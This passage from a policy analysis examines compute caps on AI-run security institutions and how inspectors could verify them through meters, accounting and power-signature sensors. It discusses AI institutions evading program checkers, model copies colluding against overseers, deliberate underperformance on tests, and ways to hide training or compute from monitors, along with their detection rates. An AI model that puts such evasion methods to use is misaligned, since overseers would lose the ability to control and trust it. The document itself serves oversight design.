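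A compute cap therefore doesn't give human overseers a way to predict what an institution will do with little computation. If the result carried over directly to the 10-megawatt site, an always-correct check of one year's work could occupy a second site of similar size for a year. The check would also cover only actions that somebody had specified in advance. As Pérez-Acle acknowledges, the forbidden operation in the theorem is a specified event, not a model of harm. A security agency would also respond to outside events that its overseers could not feed into a test beforehand.

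The theorem describes the worst case, and most programs are easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program, excluding those whose status remained unknown. But random programs aren't written to evade a test. In another experiment, every checker that used less than the full budget failed against a program written to defeat it. An AI-run institution that knew how its overseers' checker worked might be able to write such programs.

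Overseers still have several workable methods. They can approve only programs that match a list of simple, recognisable forms, though this means rejecting many safe ones. They can also let programs run and block forbidden actions as they occur. Pérez-Acle also recommends wording rules so that compliance is visible. For example, a rule that an institution must publish a signed statement before it acts is easier to check than a rule that it must never do a certain thing. A budget helps mainly with test runs, because it guarantees that they end.

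### A cap that is too low

A security institution also needs computing of its own to check other people's programs, which it has to do. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs using *m* bits of memory must use roughly *m* bits or more. If a cap leaves the institution with much less computing than the criminals or hostile states it has to restrain, it must rely on checks that reject many harmless programs or sometimes make mistakes.

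A low cap is also likely to block useful work before it prevents harm. Puri measured the computing used for several ordinary tasks, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls and detecting spam. Each used more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A cap low enough to stop an institution from running a phishing campaign could therefore also stop it from developing a filter against one.

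A suitable cap gives the institution enough compute to do its job, but not so much that its power becomes intolerable. If the job requires more compute than is tolerable, no suitable cap exists. The amount the job requires depends on how much compute others have. If the whole world obeyed the limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities that Scher and colleagues propose, a security institution could manage with far less than if it faced a hostile state with large or hidden data centres. Overseers therefore cannot choose a cap by studying the institution alone, and they may have to raise it if its opponents gain compute.

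Raising the cap will not always help. Puri warns that defenders may lose even with a large advantage in compute, because designing and releasing a biological weapon may be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine.

When no single cap is suitable, overseers could divide the work among several institutions, each too small to seize control alone. Arbel and colleagues expect a similar check among A-corps, because companies that benefit from a stable legal order would have reason to act together against one that attacked it. But they also point out that an AI that knows its own goals may infer that exact copies of it share them. Security institutions that all ran the same model might therefore side with one another against their overseers. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring the institutions to use models trained in different ways.

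## Whether a fixed cap still binds as algorithms improve

A compute cap that is low enough today may be too high in three years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations. An institution can adopt their methods without buying more chips or exceeding its cap.

If an institution has a fixed amount of work, better algorithms may let it finish below the cap, which then no longer binds. An institution that can always find more work will keep reaching the cap, but will get more done each year with the same compute. This case is probably more common. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that people spend more on AI in total as it gets cheaper, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Inspectors would then see the institution using its full compute allowance, and could easily conclude that the cap was keeping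 its power constant when its power was growing.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Efficiency is 1 in a chosen base year. If a later method needs a sixth as many operations for the same result, its efficiency is 6, and each of its operations counts as six base-year operations.

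*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, training would be 6³ = 216 times as efficient after three years. The 10-megawatt site would still have its 7,100 H100s and perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, but it could do training that would have taken 216 such sites at the start. To hold its effective compute constant, overseers would have to cut the cap to 1/216 of the original. An older estimate put the gain at a little under threefold a year. At threefold, effective compute would grow by a factor of 27 in three years.

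| Years since the cap was set | Effective compute, threefold gain | Chips that keep it constant | Effective compute, sixfold gain | Chips that keep it constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,100 | 1 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 3 | 2,370 | 6 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 9 | 790 | 36 | 200 |
| 3 | 27 | 260 | 216 | 33 |

A cap on electricity weakens faster, because new chips also do more work per joule. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) equates Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips, with a 32-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, or about 41% a year. If operations per joule improved at that pace, a site with a fixed 10 megawatts would perform 2.8 times as many operations after three years. Its effective compute would then be about 610 times the original if algorithms improved sixfold a year, and 76 times if they improved threefold. Caps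 on FLOP or H100-equivalents avoid this extra loss, since neither unit changes when the institution replaces its chips.

Falling prices also weaken money caps. CatalystNeuro calculated in August 2026 that a given level of AI ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. An institution that spent a fixed $1 million a year on AI services could therefore have bought about thirty times as much work of the same standard as the year before.

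The sixfold figure describes training, whereas an AI-run institution mostly runs finished models, but it can be roughly converted. The computation needed to train a model is proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text it reads. Under the recipe that became standard in 2022, developers increase both in equal proportion. If that also holds when better algorithms reduce training computation sixfold each year, the number of parameters would fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. The computation needed to write each token would fall by the same factor, or about 15 times over three years. A site that could run 280,000 agents at the start could then run about four million of the same ability.

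The true figure could be higher or lower. Many developers train small models on more text than the recipe recommends, which further reduces the compute needed for inference. But reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, use far more tokens for each answer.

### How Ho and colleagues got their estimate

Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, first put very different models on one scale of ability. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve based on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. Fitting all the scores at once gave each model a single capability number, such as 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

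They then related this number to the computation used for training:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is capability, *F* is the number of operations and *k* shows how much extra compute helps. The quality of the algorithms is *b*. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama, Meta's openly available models, because the models within a family share their algorithms and data and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

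e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9.

This result depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama families imply annual gains of fivefold and fourfold. Extra compute helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so algorithms must account for more of the observed progress, and the implied annual gain is twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. A fiftyfold annual gain would multiply effective compute by 125,000 over three years.

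The same equation shows how a fixed cap affects capability. With *F* constant, capability rises by about 0.3 units a year, while the best models have improved by 0.55. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, freezing training compute would therefore stop slightly less than half of the progress. After three years, the best model that a fixed amount of training compute could produce would have gained 0.9 units, somewhat less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, this gain is smaller than a factor of 216 suggests, but it is still large for an institution whose limit has not moved. Ho and colleagues also found that their scale is closely related to the length of task a model can finish, and by that relation a gain of 0.3 units a year would triple the length every year.

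### Gains that depend on scale

The equation assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this assumption. Gundlach and colleagues tested it with experiments on innovations from before 2023 and concluded that the benefit depends on the size of the run.

An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to do equally well. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold gain, because some partly duplicate others. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better training data, brought the total to about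 76-fold.

They then trained models of several sizes and found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with compute. They extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they assign to notable models of 2023, and attribute a 352-fold gain at that scale to the switch to transformers and a 3,360-fold gain to all the innovations together. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might have been only twentyfold, less than Moore's law would have delivered in a decade.

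The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 3,360-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

These findings would reassure the overseers of a very small institution. But the 10-megawatt site performs 1.3 × 10²² operations in about an hour and a quarter, so it could use nearly every innovation in the study at a scale where the innovation is effective.

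However, some of the historical gain came from developers using the same algorithm at larger scales, and a capped institution would miss that part. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason. Researchers with little compute might also overlook an algorithm that looks useless in a small test. But these effects on progress apply when everyone is capped. If only one institution is capped, companies elsewhere will go on building larger models and finding such algorithms, and the institution can adopt any that work at its own scale.

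Efficiency gains are also hard to write into law because their measured size can depend on the scale of the models and the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size. A rule that adjusted a cap for "gains in algorithmic efficiency" would have to name the comparison algorithm and the scale, or lawyers could defend widely different figures.

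### An institution that improves its own algorithms

An institution may also look for better algorithms itself. About half of the 36 innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, and the 10-megawatt site has almost 900 times as many chips. If research were limited to 15% of those chips, the site could still supply more than 130 research groups with eight chips each.

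The list counts small and large improvements equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes accounted for most of the gains. If those changes need large experiments, a cap would slow research more than the count suggests. Even so, a cap low enough to prevent algorithmic research would leave the institution with too little compute for almost anything else.

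Research of this kind can feed on itself. A more efficient model does more research with the same chips, and that research may produce an even more efficient model. A simple growth model shows what a cap does to this loop. Let *E* be algorithmic efficiency and *c* the physical compute that the institution devotes to research, so that its effective research effort is *cE*. Suppose that more effort brings diminishing returns, measured by *λ*, and that new ideas get harder to find as *E* rises, measured by *β*. The growth rate of efficiency is then

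*g* = *a* *c*^*λ* *E*^(*λ* − *β*),

where *a* is a constant. If *λ* is greater than *β*, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is smaller, progress slows down.

The cap controls *c*. With *λ* at 0.5, for example, cutting research compute by 90% reduces the growth rate at any given level of efficiency by about 68%. But *c* has no effect on whether *λ* is greater than *β*. A cap can therefore delay runaway improvement, perhaps for a long time, without ruling it out. The model's assumption that efficiency reduces the compute needed for all research favors the institution. If researchers have to test their ideas in experiments of a fixed size, progress depends more on physical compute and the cap limits it more effectively.

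In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers much the same situation, in which AI systems improve their own software without more hardware. He accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make runaway improvement less likely, because past progress looks faster than it would have been at a constant scale. But he thinks the correction is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because their compute grows little between measurements. AI companies have not published the data that would settle this, and he calls on them to do so.

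### What happened to legal thresholds

A fixed compute threshold in a law can quickly go out of date, just as a fixed cap can. The EU sets its threshold for AI developers at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets one at 10²⁶.

As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build powerful models without reaching it.

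On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this had already happened. Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included systems that had set performance records. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, added that outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

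The 10-megawatt site would need 13 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. With Anthropic's algorithms and data, one such site could have trained many of the year's Claude models in about a year or less, but it would have had no compute left for anything else. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since it suggests a cluster too small to attract monitoring may soon be enough for a dangerous model. The totals reportedly include reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

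McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own can miss capable models. His example was a test in July 2026 during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By his account, the rules did not cover the incident because they relied on this threshold. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models. It might also affect Anthropic more than its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

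David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ four days before the disclosure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller developers would find it harder than large ones to pay for compliance, which would favour established companies. He also said that 10²⁵ was about a hundred times below the level of leading models. Anthropic's figures undercut that comparison, since some of its leading models were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. The figures do not address his concern about cost, because a small company's model may cross 10²⁵ without being especially capable. Anthropic's proposal to restrict the rule to large developers addresses that concern better.

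A cap on one AI-run institution would not burden small companies, so overseers could set it low without facing Sacks's objection. The disclosure should still worry them, because it showed that outsiders had been wrong about the compute behind some of the most closely studied models, and outsiders learned this only because the developer told them. Estimates of efficiency rely on such figures, so outsiders who overestimate a model's training compute will also underestimate how efficient its algorithms are.

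### What a training total leaves out

Even an accurate total of training compute omits some of what makes a model capable. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute used in their final training run may be a poor measure of the compute behind their abilities. A distilled model can stay below a compute threshold that its teacher exceeded.

Capability also depends on the compute used for inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though it required much more inference. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents in tests solved harder tasks when they could use more compute for each attempt. The apparent speed of AI progress also changed with the amount of compute allowed. Scaffolding, the software that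 lets a model use tools or divide up a job, can also give agents new abilities without further training.

A cap on an institution's total computation covers more than a training threshold does, because it also counts the computation used for long reasoning. It still misses the computation that went into a distilled model supplied by someone else, and it doesn't distinguish good scaffolding from bad.

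### A falling cap

Overseers could respond by lowering the cap every year. If they divide it by *s* each year while efficiency grows by a factor of *g*, then after *t* years the institution's effective compute is

(*g*/*s*)^*t*

times what it was at the start. It stays constant only if *s* equals *g*. Suppose they expect a sixfold gain and the true gain is threefold. After three years, the institution has an eighth of the effective compute they intended, and may be unable to do its job. If they expect threefold and get sixfold, it has eight times too much.

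Outsiders could check a falling cap as easily as a fixed one. The law would state a number for each year, and inspectors would count the remaining chips and confirm that the rest had left the site. The difficult part is choosing *s*, which overseers would do in advance and in public. Like an annual appropriation, the schedule would also favour the overseers when they disagreed among themselves, because the limit would tighten unless they voted to change it.

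Recent experience suggests any schedule would need revision. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which falls as models get better at predicting text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then began to fall by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Part of the acceleration may come from extra compute rather than better algorithms, and Radar Digital notes that measures of capability did not speed up to the same degree. But anyone who set a schedule in 2025 by extending the earlier trend would have had reason to doubt it within months.

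The schedule could also become unworkable. If it cut the cap sixfold each year, the 10-megawatt site would have 33 chips left after three years, about as many as it takes to run one copy of a large model today. An equally able model would probably be smaller by then, but the institution would have gained nothing from three years of progress, while criminals and hostile states would have gained a great deal. Overseers would face strong pressure to raise the cap.

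### A cap relative to the rest of the world

A cap could instead be set relative to the computing power that others have. Overseers might allow the institution a fixed fraction of the world's AI chips, or let it train a model with at most a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run elsewhere. If everyone uses the same algorithms, improvements to them don't change the balance between the institution and its opponents.

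A relative cap would rise quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. A cap tied to that trend would grow almost 70-fold in three years, and with sixfold annual algorithmic gains the institution's effective compute would grow nearly 15,000-fold. The institution would be no stronger relative to well-equipped states, but far stronger relative to citizens, who do not own data centres. A relative cap therefore protects against an institution outgrowing its rivals, but offers little protection against one that turns on the public.

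A cap on an institution's share of the world's chips also does not help if the institution finds a better algorithm and keeps it secret, because its share of effective compute would grow while its share of chips stayed the same.

A cap set relative to the largest training run or the world's chip supply is harder to check than a fixed cap, because inspectors need both the institution's own compute and a figure from outside it. McCandlish acknowledged that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a limit tied to the largest training run would depend on figures that few companies publish. A limit set as a share of the world's chips would be easier to check because few companies make them, but inspectors would still have to estimate how many chips were in use and how many had been scrapped.

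### Limits on pretraining loss

Limits on loss are meant to measure the result of training directly, whatever combination of compute and algorithms produced it. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%.

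Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that loss, or the equivalent measure, perplexity, could become a shared standard for AI developers. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, so he wants developers to agree on limits in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

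oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for his first objection, that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital notes that the index scores come from tests with different set-ups. Small differences therefore mean little, but a gap of 22 points is hard to dismiss.

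The other two objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. Developers could change the reported loss by organising training or formatting the test differently. They would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

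Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could manipulate the test. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. They also warn that unused algorithms would accumulate under the limit. If someone stole them, or if a company abandoned the limit, capability could jump almost to the level it would have reached without the limit. They still support the proposal, preferably with restrictions on algorithmic research as well, because a delay has value even if some of it is lost later.

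Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token, so a shared limit would stop Anthropic sooner. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a common test, and measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this distortion.

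For an AI-run institution, overseers could test each model before the institution received it. The calculation is simple arithmetic, but they could not do it from counts made at the site. They would need the model as it was before its later training, a test text the developer had never seen, and auditors able to read the training code. Afterwards they would have to ensure that the institution ran the tested model and did not train it further.

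### Capability tests

Tests of finished models avoid Kaplan's first objection because they reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Instead of a limit on loss, Anthropic proposes having independent evaluators inside the company assess a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and AI's contribution to developing new systems.

Overseers cannot count any of this from outside. Evaluators have to choose the tasks and, as AISI's results show, how much compute the model may use on each one. A model could pass a test with a small compute budget, then become far more capable when the institution gives it a thousand times as much. The model might also deliberately underperform. In December 2026 the leading models often recognised that they were being tested, and Pachocki expects this to increase. Overseers who want a cap because they cannot follow an AI system's reasoning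 would then depend on that system to show them what it can do.

Capability tests may be more useful for deciding when to change a cap than for replacing it. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. The method needs only benchmark results for models in general, so overseers could apply it without the institution's cooperation. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which progress had not sped up. Automatically lowering the cap after every alarm would often penalize the institution for noise, so overseers would have to investigate first, while inspectors kept counting chips against the existing limit.

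## Measuring consumption at declared sites

A declared site is a facility whose chips and workloads the institution has reported to outside inspectors. The inspectors can count the chips and work out how much computation they could have done in a year, and the institution tells them what the chips did. Compute accounting compares the two:

possible computation = verified declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder.

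If the remainder is small, the institution had little room for unreported work on those chips. A small remainder does not show whether the institution has other chips elsewhere.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how rival states could use such accounts to check each other's large AI projects. They warn that many of the tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat. The calculations are the same for an AI-run institution, though the suspected party would be the institution instead of a foreign government.

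### The balance at the 10-megawatt site

The 10-megawatt site described earlier has 7,100 H100s averaging 40% of their rated speed. Suppose the chips are idle 7% of the time, as in an example by Dean and Larsen, and inspectors can match another 87% of the time to work they have verified.

| | Share | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified declared work | 87% | 54 million | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Idle time | 7% | 4.4 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
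| Unexplained remainder | 6% | 3.7 million | 5.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Possible computation | 100% | 62 million | 9 × 10²⁵ |

The remainder could be due to bad record-keeping, or it could be 426 chips running in secret all year. That would be enough compute for five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. It would also be enough for an AI to plan a surprise attack 27 million times, writing a hundred long drafts each time.

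Compute accounting can rule out a large secret project but not a small one. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and say that small deployments could probably go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

The remainder can also do more as algorithms improve. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, after two years an unexplained 6% of the site's compute could do about twice as much training as the whole site could at the start.

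### Busy chips and useful work

Counting chip-hours is fairly easy. An A100 draws between about 60 and 100 watts when idle and around 370 when busy, so a meter on each server can show which machines were working. Measuring how many operations a busy chip performed is much harder. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, the share of its rated speed that goes into useful work, can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it.

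Suppose the institution declares 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of what the site can do. It explains that its chips averaged only 20% of their rated speed because its agents mostly write text, which uses chips inefficiently. That would account for every chip-hour. But if the chips averaged 40%, the declared work took only half the year, leaving the other half available for undeclared work.

Inspectors can protect themselves by assuming that the institution worked efficiently:

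chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × best achievable utilisation).

An H100 has a rated speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the best achievable utilisation is 40%, the declared work explains

4.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 31 million chip-hours,

which leaves 31 million unexplained. The trouble is that an honest institution with badly tuned software would get the same result as a cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors offer such an operator technical help, and perhaps compensation.

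Recomputation also makes it harder to measure the compute used in training. Each training step runs the model to make a prediction (the forward pass), then works backwards to calculate how to adjust its parameters (the backward pass). The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes up memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Engineers therefore distinguish "model FLOP", the operations that training requires, from "hardware FLOP", the operations that the chip performs, including any recalculation.

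The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four. An institution that claimed to repeat it but stored the results instead could use a quarter of its reported operations for something else. Inspectors could refuse to accept recomputation as an explanation for extra operations, but this would make training much less efficient. In inference, the counts with and without recomputation are normally equal, so an institution that mostly runs finished models is easier to check.

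Inspectors could also record how a machine's power use or network traffic varies over time, without counting operations. They would accept the machine's chip-hours as explained if the pattern matched the declared work. This needs instruments that show more than a monthly total.

### Electricity meters

Of the available instruments, the utility's electricity meter relies least on the institution. The utility owns it and already reads it for billing. Its accuracy is also easy to check, because the energy entering a line must equal the energy leaving it, apart from small losses. If meters at the substation and the site disagree by more than those losses, one of them is wrong or somebody is diverting power.

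*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that common classes of billing meter are accurate to 0.5%, 0.2% or, at the junctions between regional grids, 0.1%. In practice they can be more accurate. Two 0.5%-class meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. At the 10-megawatt site, an error of 0.5% is 50 kilowatts, enough to power about 36 chips and their cooling.

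An institution could bypass the meter with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, so inspectors would have to walk the site. They would also want separate meters for the chips and the cooling. Parshall puts cooling at between 30% and 110% of the power the computers use. An institution that needed 30% for cooling but claimed 60% could run 23% more chips on the same supply. A site meter reveals almost nothing about the content of the work, which is an advantage when the site belongs to a security agency.

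The weak step is converting measured energy into a number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that one operation on an A100 used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since arithmetic on short whole numbers uses far less energy than arithmetic on long decimals. Multiplying zeros also took roughly half as much energy as multiplying numbers chosen to use a lot of it. The operator controls both the format and the values, which a meter outside the site can't detect.

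Their calculation of how much work could hide behind an honest-looking bill goes as follows. The institution declares *C* operations in the common 16-bit format. Each costs between *r*_lo = 1.10 and *r*_hi = 2.19 picojoules. Inspectors have no grounds for complaint until the bill exceeds the most expensive honest explanation, so the institution can do the declared work at the cheap end and spend the difference. A hidden operation in an 8-bit format costs at least *r*_c = 0.51 picojoules. The chip's idle power also varies by about 41 watts, which frees a further amount of energy, Δ*E*. The energy therefore allows

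hidden operations ≤ [(*r*_hi − *r*_lo) × *C* + Δ*E*] ÷ *r*_c.

Let *h* be the declared work as a share of the work the chip could do at its full rated speed. In the same unit, the limit is 2.14*h* + 0.26, so declaring more work leaves more room to hide undeclared work.

But the hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the free time has room for hidden work equal to 2(1 − *h*) times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The institution must stay within both limits, so the worst case is where they meet, at *h* = 0.42, with hidden work at 1.16 times that capacity. The 40% utilisation assumed for the 10-megawatt site is very close to that point.

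This upper bound gives the cheat every advantage at once, and perhaps no real program could reach it. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that matched an honest energy total while hiding at least 0.41. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed at the site, and impose every other restriction considered, the bound would fall to 0.059. At the 10-megawatt site, this would still allow 1.3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year. That is more than twice the 6% remainder in the table, because the bound is a share of the chips' rated speed and the table assumes they run at 40% of it. The site figure is only a rough guide, because the measurements come from one A100 and the researchers treated the chip's own energy counter as a trusted laboratory instrument.

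The same meter can thus check a cap on electricity to within half a per cent and a cap on operations hardly at all.

### The rhythm of training

A site's power use can also show what kind of work it is doing, which matters if overseers let an institution run finished models but forbid it to train a successor. When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause computing about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use repeatedly falls and rises. Most smart meters report only every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow to show these swings.

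In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated that a meter would need to take at least two readings a second. They tested a detection method on simulated power data from a site that was supposed to be doing inference. It caught at least 96% of five-minute periods of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of periods without training.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was drastically varying how much work the chips did between pauses. In its strongest form it hid 73% of five-minute periods, but a verifier watching for a whole day still caught 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, a model trained this way also needed 93% more computation to do equally well. Under a cap, that extra computation counts against the allowance.

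A cheaper way to mislead inspectors would be to put batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the load. Operators may install them anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter on the chips' side of the batteries.

All of this evidence is simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but nobody has compared the model of inference power with real data. Legitimate work that repeats once a second can set off the alarm, so an alarm is a reason to investigate the site, not proof of a violation.

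### Sensors on the power cable

A sensor closer to the chip picks up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The clearest sign of training is a quieter signal while the chip updates the model's parameters.

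Disguising training slowed it by between 28% and 69%. The best disguise made small updates to a limited set of parameters and mixed them in with ordinary inference. A detector trained on other disguises, but not this one, caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. After Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update, the detector caught it at least 98% of the time.

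The inspectors would have to own these sensors, fit them inside the site and probably keep someone there to guard them.

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) showed that inspectors may not need such examples. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU while it was idle, training or running inference. He then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training under five disguises.

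In a further test, the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. With a sample of 188 episodes, the true miss rate could still be one or two in every hundred.

The method depends on the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was honestly idle. Inspectors would easily notice that error, but a corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the operator runs training while the inspectors are making the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising false alarms on honest work, so the inspectors have no sign that anything is wrong.

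They would therefore need to be certain what the chip was doing during the recording, for instance by running the declared software themselves. They would have to repeat this whenever the institution changed its models, and each new recording would be another chance to corrupt the reference.

### From one GPU to a data centre

A test on one GPU leaves much unknown about a site with 7,100, and the most obvious problem is false alarms. If every chip had its own monitor and each raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 800 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the real number could be far lower or several times higher. Inspectors would have to ignore brief alarms or combine readings from many chips, and nobody has shown how well detection would then work.

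On a single A100, the rhythm of training changes the power draw by only about 0.4%, but Kimpson and colleagues consider one card a poor stand-in for a facility. Large training runs may be easier to spot than these experiments suggest, because their GPUs pause to exchange results with each other, unlike a lone GPU. However, a meter that serves a whole row of machines measures the combined draw of many jobs, and the power supplies between the meter and the chips blur the signal.

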